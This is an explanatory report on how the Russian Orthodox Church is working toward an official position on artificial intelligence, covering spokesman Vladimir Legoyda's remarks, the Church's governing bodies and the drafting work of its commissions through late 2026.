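# Vladimir Legoyda and the Russian Orthodox Church's work on an official position on artificial intelligence

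## Who speaks for the Russian Orthodox Church on AI, and what would count as its official position?

Vladimir Legoyda is the chief spokesman of the Moscow Patriarchate, the institution of the Russian Orthodox Church headed by Patriarch Kirill, and often talks in public about artificial intelligence. In *Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на Архиерейском Совещании*, his report to a meeting of bishops, Patriarch Kirill (2023) counted 402 bishops, 41,409 priests and deacons, and 40,895 churches and other places of worship in the Church. The Church has not adopted a document on AI. One of its consultative bodies has been preparing a text, and in October 2026 the Holy Synod, the small body of bishops that governs the Church under the Patriarch, made its bioethics commission responsible for working out a position. Until the bishops adopt something, readers have to infer the Church's view of AI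 from interviews, speeches and minutes, which vary widely in authority.

The question became practical in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT and the year Yandex and Sberbank released Russian-language equivalents. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Russian Orthodox Communities*, Dushakova and Dushakova (2024) collected 3,043 messages from that year from Medialogia, a database that monitors Russian social media and news. They kept messages in which an AI term appeared within 25 words of a religious one, and looked at how people described the technology and what they did with it. Most of the discussion was about limits and dangers. Hardly anyone objected to everyday use, but people did object when a machine seemed to encroach on the divine or on the human being as the image of God. They used AI mainly to make pictures. In February 2023, for instance, Valaam Monastery posted nine Midjourney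 images of itself and got a lively response. The study records first reactions and is now dated. The researchers also acknowledge gaps in their data. Social media profiles rarely show the owner's denomination, and Old Believers, whose communities are separate from the Moscow Patriarchate, told them privately that they used ChatGPT regularly but didn't mention it online.

Much of the argument in 2023 started from a remark by an individual churchman. In April, leading Russian media reported that the Church was calling for a ban on robots with human faces and voices. Dushakova and Dushakova traced the story to a university round table, where Fyodor Lukyanov, a priest who chairs the Patriarchal Commission on Family Issues, had given a paper. He had proposed banning programs from being given human features and requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. Social media users shared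 this one priest's proposal as a demand from the whole Church.

### Legoyda's office

Legoyda has a better claim to speak for the Church than a priest at a round table because he chairs the Synodal Department for the Church's Relations with Society and the Media. He has led it since December 2015, when the Holy Synod created it by merging two older departments. (The Statute of the Russian Orthodox Church (2013), the Church's constitution, still lists the two separately.) His job includes acting as a press secretary. When the Synod met on 16 July 2026, Legoyda announced its decisions on theological schools, as reported in Orthodoxia News Agency's *Священный Синод принял ряд решений, касающихся духовных учебных заведений* (2026). The job also includes commenting on the news. The department was commenting on AI by March 2023, when Legoyda's deputy, Vakhtang Kipshidze, told the state news agency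 RIA Novosti that nothing could replace direct contact between people.

Under the Russian Orthodox Church's Statute, synodal departments are executive bodies of the Patriarch and the Synod, and they have the right to represent both within their own competence. The Synod appoints their heads and can call them to account. As a department head, Legoyda therefore speaks with a mandate that a parish priest does not have, but he has no power to decide anything. The Statute lists what the Church acts on: Scripture and Tradition, the canons, the decisions of its councils and of the Synod, the decrees of the Patriarch, and the Statute itself. Remarks by department heads are not on the list, and no priest or believer is obliged to share Legoyda's opinion of AI.

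As head of one of the Church's main departments, Legoyda automatically belongs to the Supreme Church Council, and therefore to the Inter-Council Presence. The Presence is now preparing the AI text, and its members discuss drafts. As a layman, he has no vote in the Bishops' Council, where a text of this kind would normally end up.

### Who can decide what

The Bishops' Council, the assembly of diocesan bishops and their vicars, or assistant bishops, is the highest authority on a question like AI. *The Bishops' Council*, a chapter of the Russian Orthodox Church's Statute, makes it supreme in doctrinal, canonical, liturgical, pastoral and administrative matters, and its duties include expressing "pastoral concern for the problems of modern times". Two thirds of the members form a quorum, and resolutions pass by simple majority and take effect at once. A Local Council, in which priests, monastics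 and laity sit with the bishops, elects the Patriarch. It can also set out the Church's position on relations with society if the bishops propose this, but the Church convenes one only when it needs to.

A text on AI could wait a long time for the Bishops' Council to meet, for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the Statute, the bishops should gather at least once every four years. In July 2023 Kirill told a conference of bishops that almost six years had passed since the last Council, in 2017, a period that included the pandemic. The conference itself is not among the governing bodies in the 2013 Statute, and Kirill mentioned that circumstances had kept some bishops from reaching Moscow.

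The Holy Synod governs between Councils. It consists of the Patriarch, nine permanent members and five diocesan bishops who serve for one session each. The members decide by consensus or majority, and a decision takes effect once they have signed it. The Synod can address all the faithful and set up commissions on major theological problems. It used this sort of authority in its October 2026 decision on the bioethics commission. A later Bishops' Council may amend or annul the Synod's legislative acts. These rules do not prevent the Synod from approving a text on AI without waiting for a Council, and there is a loose precedent. In November 2012 the Inter-Council Presence sent the Synod a document on the rehabilitation of drug addicts for approval, while two others from the same meeting, on ecology and on technologies for identifying people, went to the Bishops' Council.

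In *The Canonical Structure, Ecclesial Practice and Ecclesiological Interpretation of Synodality*, Irenei, a bishop of the Russian Church Outside of Russia, writes that no bishop, the Patriarch included, has canonical authority independent of the others. He puts the Synod's authority above that of the Patriarch's own office, and rejects the comparison to a pope that outsiders can easily make. Formally, the Patriarch governs together with the Synod and answers to the councils. He sends pastoral messages, supervises the departments, and signs church-wide documents after the Synod has approved them. If he objects to a Synod decision, the members must reconsider it, and if he and the Synod still disagree, the matter goes to the Bishops' Council. The Patriarch probably has more influence than these rules suggest, since he chairs the Synod, the Bishops' Council, the Supreme Church Council and the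 Inter-Council Presence.

The Supreme Church Council coordinates the Church's departments, hears their reports and gives them instructions. It is subordinate to the Patriarch and the Synod. Kirill has spoken about AI at its sessions, including in June 2025, but giving a speech there does not make it the Church's official position.

### How a draft becomes a document

The Inter-Council Presence cannot make final decisions. The Patriarchate describes it as an advisory body that prepares decisions between councils (Russian Orthodox Church, *Patriarch Kirill opens a plenary session of the ROC Inter-Council Presence*, 2017). The Synod elects its members from bishops, clergy, monastics and laity, and reviews the membership every four years. Members can take up a subject, including AI, only if a council, the Synod or the Patriarch puts it on the agenda.

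A working group inside one of the Presence's commissions may write the first version. Pravmir's *Plenary of Inter-Council Presence of Russian Orthodox Church Takes Place* (2012) quotes Kirill describing the process as he closed the plenum (the full meeting) of November 2012. The commissions begin the work, discussion across the Church follows, an Editorial Commission draws the comments together, and the plenum debates the result. The plenum can amend the text before handing it to the Synod, which can approve it or submit it to a Bishops' Council.

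The document on church marriage went the whole way:

1. The Church discussed the subject in 2013, and the Presence's Commission on Church Law drew up a draft from the results.
2. The Editorial Commission, under the Patriarch, finished the draft.
3. In August 2015 the Presence released it for comment, both to the dioceses and to anyone who cared to respond online, according to Pravoslavie.ru's *Draft of the document, "On Church Marriage", is published* (2015).
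4. In January 2017 the plenum amended and approved it and forwarded it to the Synod with a view to a Bishops' Council, as recorded in the Russian Orthodox Church's *Inter-Council Presence meeting completes its work* (2017).
5. The Bishops' Council adopted it at the end of that year.

That is about four years, though the drafters had centuries of canon law to draw on. Other texts take even longer. The hierarchy ordered a document on prayer with non-Orthodox Christians in 2018, and the draft reached the dioceses only in October 2024, according to OrthoChristian's *Russian Church publishes "On Issues Concerning Prayer with Non-Orthodox Christians" draft* (2024).

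News reports can make a plenum's decisions sound more final than they are. OrthoChristian's *Russian Church body delineates three categories of ecclesiastical offenses* (2021) reports that the Presence "adopted" a document on the punishment of clergy, although under the Statute the Presence can only prepare decisions for other bodies. The Presence's own wording is more exact. According to a list published by the Russian Orthodox Church, its members resolved in January 2011 to approve several drafts and submit them to the Synod for further action by a Bishops' Council. Kirill has complained about the confusion himself. Before a plenum due in March 2012, he asked the Orthodox media for regular coverage because people had misread two or three drafts, according to the Church's website.

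### What weight to give a statement

These powers suggest a ranking of statements by weight, although the ranking is an inference from the Statute and not one the Church has laid down. Interviews and conference remarks carry the least weight. Legoyda's remarks are good evidence of the Patriarchate's line at the time, but the Patriarch or the Synod could change it the next day without repealing anything. A written statement from his department is more deliberate but has no more legal force. In May 2026 the department issued one on the detention of Metropolitan Hilarion (Alfeyev) in the Czech Republic, which the Russian Orthodox Church listed among its news.

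A speech by the Patriarch counts for more because he is the primate and supervises Legoyda's department. But a speech is not a patriarchal decree, which the Statute includes in its list of what the Church acts on.

A Synod decision, by contrast, is in force from the moment of signing. It is also easy to recognise, because the Synod publishes its minutes as numbered "journals", each recording what the members heard and what they resolved, as in the Russian Orthodox Church's *Журналы Священного Синода от 12 марта 2026 года* (2026). Whether a decision sets a position on AI depends on what the members resolved. An order to a commission to work out a position requires the commission to do that work but leaves the position undecided.

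A document adopted by a Bishops' Council ranks above all of these. A draft from the Inter-Council Presence has no standing until the Synod or a Council acts on it, even if it is detailed and widely quoted in the press.

### What the Church already has on technology

The Church has no conciliar document on AI. In December 2025, the priest Tarasiy Borozenets said in OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI* that the Church had neither a single document on the matter nor a conciliar decision. In October 2026, the Synod began work on a position but did not adopt one.

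The texts the bishops have adopted are older and more general. The main one is the *Basis of the Social Concept*, which a Bishops' Council approved in 2000. Borozenets paraphrases its principle as saying that technology must serve people and not subjugate them, and that systems which infringe a person's freedom and dignity are unacceptable. He also describes churchmen whose views of AI range from alarm to moderate optimism, and says their approaches complement one another. A principle broad enough to accommodate all of them gives little help with a particular law or product.

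The same document does give the Church grounds for speaking publicly. Eiriyan (2025), in *Кесарю — кесарево…?*, a study of the Church's social work, quotes a passage from it under which the Church stays out of political struggle but may still take public positions on socially important matters and keeps the right to present them to the authorities of any country.

The closest precedent in subject is the text on identification technologies, which the plenum amended in November 2012 and the Bishops' Council adopted in February 2013. The Church has therefore taken a question about technology through the full procedure at least once, though personal data and electronic identification are a much narrower subject than AI.

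The Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople is outside Moscow's jurisdiction, and the Russian Church broke communion with it in 2018. The Patriarchate issued its own social document, *For the Life of the World*, in 2020. Nicolaidis and Costache (2026) write in the introduction to *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources* that the document mentions AI explicitly, but later in the article they write that it contains no explicit references to AI.

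## What has Legoyda said about AI and about a Church document on it?

Legoyda has talked about technology for at least ten years, but his only known remark about a Church document on it dates from 2016 and does not concern AI. On 1 October that year he spoke at a summer-school-style event on global security, and the Russian journal *Индекс безопасности* (Security Index) turned the talk into a commentary, Legoyda's *Может ли технология быть безнравственной, а религия стоять на пути развития науки?* (2016). He said that the Inter-Council Presence had the task of setting out the Church's attitude to information and communication technologies in a document, and that its members were discussing "anthropological risks", the dangers these technologies create for human beings. They attributed these risks less to religious causes than to, for example, the chance that people would lose some of their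 rights.

Legoyda named no drafters and gave no deadline. He probably had a new document in mind, because the bishops had adopted their text on identification technologies three years earlier. But he said nothing that connects it with the text on AI that the Presence is preparing now.

The state news agency TASS interviewed Legoyda twice in 2026. When it asked him about AI in May, he did not mention a document. The Orthodox outlet Radonezh (2026) reported that the Presence's commission on public life, culture, science and information, where the AI text is being prepared, met on 24 June. On 22 October, RIA Novosti's *В РПЦ выработают церковную позицию по ИИ* (2026) reported the Synod's order to its bioethics commission. About five weeks later, TASS asked Legoyda what the Patriarch thought of AI and which sins belonged to the digital age. He mentioned neither the bioethics commission nor its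 assignment. This is weak evidence of anything, since the interviewer had not asked about them, but it does make Legoyda a poor source on who is writing the document and when it might be ready.

### A neutral tool, with doubts

Legoyda's general view of technology starts from the Book of Genesis. In the 2016 commentary he says that God sent Adam and Eve out of Paradise to save them, because they could no longer survive there after the Fall, and that people have needed technology to stay alive ever since. He concludes that Christianity takes the same attitude to every technology, whether a wheel, an aeroplane or a social network, and that what matters is whether people use it or abuse it. He gives the Church Fathers' example of a knife, which can slice bread or kill a man and is in itself neither good nor evil.

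He admitted that some Orthodox thinkers disagree. He said the Greek metropolitan John Zizioulas believed that some inventions in information technology were inherently unfit for any good purpose. He also mentioned activists who warn of a "beast computer" in Brussels that could destroy humanity.

Legoyda applied the same framework to AI at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in 2025. According to Borozenets's summary in an article for OrthoChristian, Legoyda said that the development of AI is not a global problem for the Church, only a particular case for the Christian philosophy of technology. The summary is second-hand, but it closely matches the 2016 text. Borozenets counts Legoyda among the moderate optimists, together with Archpriest Dimitry Smirnov, who compared AI to a knife.

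This principle rules out almost nothing in advance, because its effect depends on what counts as abuse. On that question, Legoyda has been most definite about control. In April 2021 he told believers worried by the pace of digital reform in Russia that digital technology was not sinful, but that neither the state nor business should use it to control a person's life, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Moscow Patriarchate official* (2021). He had made a similar point about electronic records in 2016, when he said the Church did not need to know why a citizen preferred a paper passport, but wanted the state to guarantee that people who refused the electronic system would keep their rights.

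At least once Legoyda has questioned the principle that no instrument is good or bad in itself. spzh.eu's *The Church* reports an undated radio appearance in which he talked mainly about automation and jobs. He expected software to threaten office workers as well as manual ones, and thought society would look different within five years. He said a responsible employer might have to either keep everyone on and lose the business, or dismiss many people to save a few jobs. He then repeated the principle, but asked whether technologies might reach a point where "they can hardly be called merely instruments". He did not answer, and said theologians had more questions than answers.

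That doubt matters for AI, because if a chatbot is more than an instrument, comparing it to a knife no longer settles much. Legoyda does not address this problem in his 2025 remarks, at least as Borozenets reports them.

### Sermons, sacraments and children

Legoyda was more specific in the first TASS interview, published at the end of May 2026. OrthoChristian published an English translation as *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed*. The interviewer began with religious content made by AI, and Legoyda replied with a joke he had seen online. In it, someone asks a computer-generated priest what should not be sung at a funeral, and the priest answers, "Take me with you." Legoyda was not sure that this counted as religious content.

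Legoyda said a priest should preach from the heart but can use a search engine or even AI to find material beforehand. He knew of seminaries and academies that used AI to show students the difference, presumably between a machine's sermon and a priest's, and he stressed that they did this only for teaching. He also had no objection to using AI for educational videos.

Legoyda said AI should be kept out of "everything related to the sacraments and confession in Orthodoxy". He called talk of confessing to an electronic assistant "completely unacceptable".

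Legoyda gave no reason for this, and his view that tools are neutral does not supply one. If AI is a neutral tool like a knife, the question is whether a priest or a believer could use it well in confession, but Legoyda excludes the whole area without asking. The reason must lie in how he understands the sacraments, and his remarks later in the interview about priests who blog hint at it. His department runs a council for the most popular of them, set up with the Patriarch's blessing. He sees the internet as another place to preach, where the problem is always how a priest behaves. But he considers some things unacceptable for a priest anywhere, and says a priest "should not stop being a priest, no matter where he is". On that view, a machine cannot hear confessions, however good its answers are, because it is not a priest.

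The reports of the interview made Legoyda's answers sound more official than they were. www1.ru wrote in the headline of *Neural networks will not replace a priest* that the Russian Orthodox Church had named the limits of digital technologies, when Legoyda had given his opinion to a journalist.

TASS asked Legoyda whether it was worth banning or restricting AI, or social networks that spread AI-generated content, for young children. He thought psychologists, paediatricians and other specialists would all agree on limiting use and not encouraging it before a certain age, which he did not specify. He blamed some of the problem on lazy parents who hand a child a tablet to avoid doing anything with the child themselves.

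But he did not support alarmist calls for bans. He wanted to see whether any thorough studies existed of the effects on children's minds and development, and he suspected there might be too little research in some areas and too many populist statements. He advised moderation for adults as well as children.

This is sensible but limited. By the end he was talking about gadgets in general, and he did not distinguish the worries about a tablet that keeps a child quiet from the different worries about a chatbot that a child confides in. He also did not say what parents or lawmakers should do until the research is available.

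He showed the same distrust of bans in November, when TASS asked him about a bill to fine online cinemas for films that discredit traditional values. Legoyda accepted that some bans were unavoidable, but he was sure that bans alone could not change the situation and put more weight on upbringing and education.

### The Patriarch, Sberbank and purgatory

The November interview is mainly about Kirill and the state of the Church, but AI comes up at the beginning and again near the question about Dante. Radonezh's *В.Р. Легойда* (2026) reprinted it on 2 December. TASS asked whether the Patriarch used messaging apps and artificial intelligence. Legoyda said that the Patriarch naturally used such things when he needed to, which leaves it unclear whether Kirill has ever used a chatbot. He added that the Patriarch has various means of communication and no private life in the ordinary sense, since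 he can never say that the working day is over.

Legoyda then said that Kirill understood current information technology very well, and cited a recent meeting as evidence. The Patriarch had received German Gref, the head of Sberbank, and his colleague Alexander Vedyakhin. They discussed AI for much of the meeting, and Legoyda said Sberbank works on it "deeply and professionally". According to Legoyda, both bankers told the Patriarch's staff afterwards that they were surprised by how well Kirill grasped the finer points.

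This story calls for some care because it is a compliment from guests, passed on by the host's own spokesman. Legoyda gave no date for the meeting and no example of the finer points, and he did not say whether they had discussed a Church document or any of the bank's products. The story does show that the Patriarch has talked about AI with the head of one of the main Russian companies developing it. The newspaper Kommersant reported it in a short item on 29 November, *В РПЦ рассказали об интересе патриарха Кирилла к ИИ* (2026), but added nothing to Legoyda's account.

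The other remark on AI was lighter. The interviewer noted that the Christmas Readings, a large annual Church conference, would be about the human being and the challenges of modern technology in January, and asked which digital sins Dante would put in his hell today. Legoyda said that it was hard to answer quickly, but suggested perhaps purgatory, rather than hell, for people who hand their own tasks over to AI completely and do not want to do anything with their own minds. Orthodox teaching has no purgatory, which belongs to Dante's Catholicism, so he was clearly playing along with the question. Still, the remark suggests that he sees the danger for ordinary users in giving up thinking, not in using AI for part of a job.

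### Where aid becomes substitution

Legoyda's examples suggest a distinction, though he does not state it as a rule, between technology that helps a person do something and technology that takes the person's place. The clearest example is the 2016 commentary, where he says that the Church has nothing against technologies that help someone who has lost an arm or an organ. He objects to transhumanist theories about making a different kind of human being, because they give man the role of the creator. The sermon, the confession and the purgatory joke follow a similar pattern.

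Legoyda's deputy, Vakhtang Kipshidze, gave their department's clearest statement of the distinction, which people could easily misattribute to Legoyda. In July 2026 Kipshidze told a Moscow radio station that the Church saw no fundamental threat in AI as long as people used it responsibly as a tool, but that it became dangerous when it took the place of a person in society and in relationships. He said that some people already worshipped AI as a quasi-religious superior mind, and called this degradation, according to Govorit Moskva's *В РПЦ усмотрели опасность в приписывании ИИ человеческих качеств* (2026). Legoyda's own answers to TASS that year were much milder.

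How much does the distinction settle? Suppose that a woman who is going to confession on Saturday evening first asks a chatbot for advice.

Legoyda has ruled out confession to an electronic assistant, which would cover a believer who tells a chatbot her sins, accepts its reassurance and stays at home. He would probably not object if she asked it to explain an old word in a prayer, since that is roughly what a priest does when he uses a chatbot to look for sermon material.

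But suppose she describes a quarrel with her mother and asks whether she sinned and what to tell the priest. She would still go to church and confess to him, so if the sermon is the right comparison, her question is preparation and is allowed. Yet Legoyda excluded everything related to confession, which surely includes working out what to confess. He did not say whether he meant only the sacrament or also the preparation for it. The paraphrase on www1.ru extends the ban to a person's spiritual life, which would rule out her question, but the site's quotation from Legoyda is narrower.

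The comparison with a sermon may not hold anyway. A priest who finds a quotation with a search engine has saved himself a chore, but if examining one's conscience is already part of repenting, a chatbot that examines a woman's conscience for her has done some of her repenting. The purgatory remark would count against her only if she left the whole job to the chatbot, and she has not done that if she reads its answer, disagrees with half of it and thinks about the rest.

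Two of Legoyda's older worries are also relevant, although he did not apply them to confession. In 2016 he considered anonymity the main moral problem of information technology. He quoted Dostoevsky's question about whether a man who had done something shameful on the Moon, and knew he would never go back, would still feel shame when he looked up at it from the Earth. Someone who admits a sin only to a chatbot is in a similar position, and may find it easy for the wrong reason, because anonymity spares them the shame. In 2021 Legoyda objected to businesses controlling people's lives. The woman has given a company a written record of her sins, but control goes further than storing what people type, so his objection would apply to her case only if the company used the record against her or to steer her.

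None of this covers what her priest should do if she arrives with a list the chatbot wrote, so he would have to decide for himself.

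## Which Church bodies are drafting a document, and what do the drafters want it to say?

Two bodies of the Moscow Patriarchate are working on AI. The AI working group, part of the Inter-Council Presence's commission on public life, culture, science and information, has been preparing a text. In October 2026 the Holy Synod made a separate body, the bioethics commission, responsible for the Church's position. Neither has published a draft, so readers can only infer the drafters' aims from their remarks to journalists and from short reports of meetings.

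### From digitalisation to AI

The Presence's commission took up AI almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Its chairman, Metropolitan Kliment of Kaluga and Borovsk, held a seminar on the subject on 17 February 2020 at the Church's Publishing Council, which he also heads. He said the Church had to give a moral assessment of digitalisation, robots and AI. According to Orthodoxia News Agency, the main speakers were the historian Dmitry Volodikhin and the writers Eduard Gevorkyan and Sergei Sizarev. Volodikhin expected many professions to become unnecessary and said people were afraid of total surveillance. Sizarev worried about autonomous weapons, and Gevorkyan feared that AI might in some cases have links to an anti-Christian ideology.

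The commission planned to use these papers for a Church-wide document on digitalisation. So AI was one topic in a broader text, possibly the one on information technology that Legoyda mentioned in 2016.

In March 2024 Kliment told a conference called "God – Man – World" that the Church's task was to study the problems AI would create for believers and raise them with the state. He said the Church could not ban the development of AI but could "raise its voice". Orthodoxia News Agency published these remarks in a Greek report, having taken them from TASS through another website. According to the report, the Synod had appointed a commission to study the ethics of AI, with Kliment at its head. This was probably his existing commission in the Presence, whose members the Synod elects, rather than a new body. It can't have been the bioethics commission, which Bishop Siluan of Peterhof chairs.

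On 18 June 2024, Kliment chaired a round table on both AI and bioethics, according to mitropolia.kz's *Bishop Gennady of Kaskelen took part in a round table* (2024).

### The bioethics commission and the Patriarch's speech

The bioethics commission, which dates from 2021, had plenty of other work besides AI. At its plenary session on 15 November 2024, it adopted recommendations on Communion for people with coeliac disease, discussed a new research centre and heard a paper on genetics. santosepulcro.co.il's *The regular plenary session of the Synodal Commission on Bioethics took place* (2024) does not mention AI. Ten days later, however, the commission helped organise a conference in Tomsk on the theology of digitalisation with a seminary, a university and a law firm, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *В Томске прошла III Всероссийская научно-практическая конференция «Душа и киберпространство»*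 (2024).

On 25 June 2025, Siluan, rather than Kliment, reported on the challenges of AI to the Supreme Church Council, which includes the heads of the Church's departments. His report was the first of three items on the agenda. The Patriarch's press service published only the report's title, but it published Kirill's opening speech in full, and Orthodoxia News Agency reprinted the speech.

Kirill began by saying that the Church had never rejected scientific progress and that an irrational fear of the future was foreign to its tradition. His main worry was that people would talk to machines instead of to each other. He admitted that a machine could respond faster than a person and sometimes give fuller answers, and he mentioned that some people already use AI as a personal psychologist. But he argued that if the bonds between people break, they may lose the ability to love, forgive and feel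 compassion. He said the Antichrist could come this way, because a humanity without these abilities could no longer tell good from evil and would accept a villain as a great leader.

The speech gives only loose guidance to people drafting a document. Kirill wanted the Church to do its own theological research and to give people convincing advice on how to remain human. He named no commission and set no deadline. In Russian he called for "a theological position" on the problems that trouble people today. The French version, Patriarcat de Moscou's *Le patriarche Cyrille préside une séance du Haut-Conseil ecclésiastique* (2025), translates this as "the position of the Church", which sounds much more like an order for an official document.

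The press service lists both Kliment and Legoyda as members of the Council. The invited guests included Vakhtang Kipshidze, who is Legoyda's deputy and the secretary of Kliment's commission, and Archpriest Alexander Abramov, the secretary of the bioethics commission. The leaders of the two bodies must therefore have known for at least a year that both bodies were interested in AI.

### The working group's text in June 2026

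Bishop Feoktist of Pereslavl and Uglich heads the AI working group. Its secretary is Father Alexander Volkov, who chairs the information commission of the Moscow city diocese. On 24 June 2026 they told Kliment's commission that they had brought in specialists from church and secular universities, and described their results so far and the next steps they expected. The members decided to continue work on the document, Radonezh reported.

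The AI text seems to have been less advanced than the other drafts on the group's agenda. The members set deadlines for comments on a text about social justice and on another about the unity of the peoples of "historical Rus". Bishop Joseph of Mozhaisk, who heads the group preparing the second text, took them through it section by section. They agreed that a draft on Russia's demographic crisis needed serious revision. The report mentions no sections, comments or deadline for the AI text, though a short summary may have left such details out.

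Radonezh describes the text as "reflecting the opinion of the Church" on new information technologies. The Orthodox Church of Kazakhstan's *Administrator of the Kazakhstan Metropolitan District Participates in Meeting* (2026) describes it in English as a document "expressing the Church's position". The text is still a draft, so both phrases describe what the drafters intend it to do.

The published attendance list includes Kipshidze but not Legoyda, Siluan or Abramov. Legoyda could still influence the text through Kipshidze, his deputy, or comment on it later as a member of the Presence, but nothing in the reports of the meeting suggests that he is writing it.

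### What the Synod decided

The Synod intervened four months later, at its session of 22 October 2026. (The same session approved a prayer to the martyred lawyers of Petrograd, as reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Утверждена молитва святым новомученикам юристам Петроградским* (2026).) RIA Novosti quoted and summarised the decision on AI from the Patriarchate's website. It has five parts:

- The bioethics commission becomes the Church body responsible for working out the Church's position on AI "and other high technologies".
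- The commission must then present the results of its work to the *Svyashchennonachalie*, the Church's hierarchy.
- It must work on these subjects with the relevant state authorities, the scientific and business communities, and public organisations.
- It takes a new name, the Synodal Commission on Bioethics and High Technologies.
- It must involve representatives of other Church bodies whose work overlaps with the subjects it is considering.

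The word "hierarchy" could mean the Patriarch, the Synod or the bishops as a whole, though in practice the results would probably go to the Patriarch and the Synod first. The quoted passages contain no deadline and no requirement that the position be a document, although the Church would normally produce one.

### What this means for the existing draft

In the passages that RIA Novosti quoted, the Synod did not mention the Inter-Council Presence, the AI working group or its text, nor did it dissolve the group, tell it to stop or order it to hand anything over.

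The rest is inference. Since the Synod has made one body responsible, Feoktist's group can probably no longer expect to take its own text to the Synod as the Church's position. The order to involve other Church bodies gives the bioethics commission an obvious way to bring in Feoktist and Volkov and whatever they have written. The commission could also start a new draft and consult them as a courtesy.

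A document on gene therapy set a recent precedent for a handover between the same two institutions. A different commission of the Presence, on theology, wrote the first version, discussed and revised it many times, and approved it. After the Synod created the bioethics commission in 2021, Kirill gave his blessing for the subject to move there. The bioethics commission reworked the text with geneticists, published a new version for comment in the first half of 2026 and then prepared the final one. Moscow City News Agency's *Священный синод принял документ об отношении РПЦ к генотерапии* (2026) includes the Patriarchate's summary of this history.

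The Synod adopted the gene therapy document on 16 July 2026, with a Bishops' Council to review it later, according to OrthoChristian's *Russian Synod adopts document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics* (2026). If the AI document follows the same route, it could be in force before the next Bishops' Council. The process might still be slow, since the gene therapy document may have spent up to five years with the bioethics commission, even though another commission had already approved the draft. The AI working group's text had not reached that stage in June. Gene therapy was also a natural subject for bioethics specialists, while AI would require them to address labour, education and war. Nobody has announced a transfer of the AI draft like the one Kirill blessed for gene therapy.

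Eleven days before the Synod met, Yevgenia Zhukovskaya, a member of the bioethics commission, said that the commission was already working on the ethics of regulating AI, according to Vesti's *Эксперт Жуковская заявила, что РПЦ необходимо использовать ИИ как инструмент* (2026). So in effect the Synod chose between two bodies that were both already at work. Zhukovskaya also belongs to the Inter-Council Presence, so she may be a link between them.

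### The first meeting with business

The commission soon began using its new mandate. On 28 November 2026, Abramov, Zhukovskaya and two others from the commission met Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy chairman of Sberbank's board, at the bank's annual AI conference. Vedyakhin was one of the two bankers who, according to Legoyda, had been impressed by Kirill's grasp of the subject. The bank's side also included Andrei Neznamov, who chairs the commission that implements Russia's AI ethics code.

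According to the commission's account, which Radonezh reprinted, Abramov said that the Church and Sberbank had been cooperating for some time through a national commission on AI ethics and an advisory council that they had set up together. He said they had now reached a new stage and needed to compare notes. Vedyakhin promised that the bank would do everything to find "the right balance".

The two sides also discussed developing technology in a way that takes the Church's position into account. The Church does not yet have one, so Sberbank is well placed to influence it. The Synod ordered the commission to talk to business, and a drafter who has never spoken to a developer would probably write a worse text. But Sberbank sells AI, so the commission would do well to hear also from people who use the products or lose work to them. The published list of participants includes nobody from the AI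 working group.

### Where the drafters agree

All the drafters who have spoken about the matter want to keep AI from being regarded as a person. According to Tarasiy Borozenets's survey for OrthoChristian, Kliment considers it categorically unacceptable to declare AI a moral subject or a personality, and wants a common terminology for discussing the ethics of AI. Kipshidze also warned against associating a machine with a human personality in a July 2026 interview with Govorit Moskva.

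Zhukovskaya applies the same idea to education. She told Vesti that the Church should learn to use AI as an auxiliary tool but should not hand it the functions of a teacher and mentor, or let it replace the reason God gave people. A document would have to define this limit more precisely. A program that repeatedly explains fractions to a child is doing part of a teacher's job, but many teachers would welcome the help, and Zhukovskaya may have been thinking mainly of moral and spiritual guidance.

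Volkov has spoken mostly about worship. In 2023 he told a forum on AI ethics that no priest would pick up a phone and read parishioners a sermon written by "a conditional Alice", meaning Yandex's voice assistant or something like it. www1.ru's *The Russian Orthodox Church will not use neural networks to write texts* presented this as the Church refusing to use AI for writing, but Volkov was predicting how priests would behave. His prediction is compatible with Legoyda's view that a priest may use AI to find material.

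Volkov came closer to a general rule in October 2026, after a Catholic parish in Belarus consecrated an AI-made icon of the Catholic saint Carlo Acutis. He said that people could use the products of AI where they were beneficial and should deliberately limit them where there were risks. He saw no objective need for them in church, where the human and personal element had to remain, as reported in Vesti's *В РПЦ предупредили о рисках использования ИИ в сакральной сфере* (2026). Few people would disagree with the general rule, but it leaves open who weighs the benefits against the risks. His response to the icon is a more useful guide to his thinking, because there he put the burden of proof on the people who want to use AI.

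Kliment and Professor Alexander Ilyinsky wrote the book *Between Code and Conscience: Artificial Intelligence and the Human Person*, and everyone at the June meeting received a copy. Radonezh calls the book a contribution to the working group's subject that is also meant to educate a wide audience. The commission has not adopted it as a draft.

Abramov, on the bioethics commission's side, has pointed out that the Church Fathers left no direct instructions about technology, which is a difficulty for all the drafters. Borozenets reports that Abramov looks for help in the Russian philosophy of technology of the early twentieth century. He is probably the A. A. Abramov who wrote *Религиозно-этические проблемы искусственного интеллекта* (2020), an article on expert opinion about AI and the position of the Vatican. The author thought that a romantic period of inflated expectations and excessive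 anxiety was ending.

### Feoktist's proposal for regulation

Feoktist has come closest to saying what the Church should do. In an interview on 18 October 2026, four days before the Synod's decision, he called for state regulation and joint church-state regulation of AI technologies and what they produce (Vesti, *В РПЦ призвали ввести церковно-государственное регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

Feoktist expected the Church to end up checking AI content much as the Publishing Council reviews books, and deciding whether it was fit to distribute and good for the soul. The Council can permit a book, recommend it or advise people to forget about it, and books in church shops carry its stamp.

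It is unclear how much content he meant. The existing stamp governs what church shops sell, and extending it to AI-made prayer books or icons in those shops would be a modest step the Church could take alone. If he meant AI content in general, the Church would be judging material for people of other faiths and none, and would need the state to enforce its decisions. His talk of church-state regulation suggests he meant AI content in general, though his example suggests something narrower.

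The comparison with books also fails for chatbots. A reviewer can read a book once and stamp it because the text stays the same, but an Orthodox publisher's chatbot for questions about fasting would write a new answer for each person who asks. The Publishing Council could test a few hundred answers and approve the product, but it would have to test again whenever the publisher changed the model. It could also insist that the chatbot only quote approved texts. The stamp would then work, but the product would be closer to a search engine.

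### The Vatican's documents

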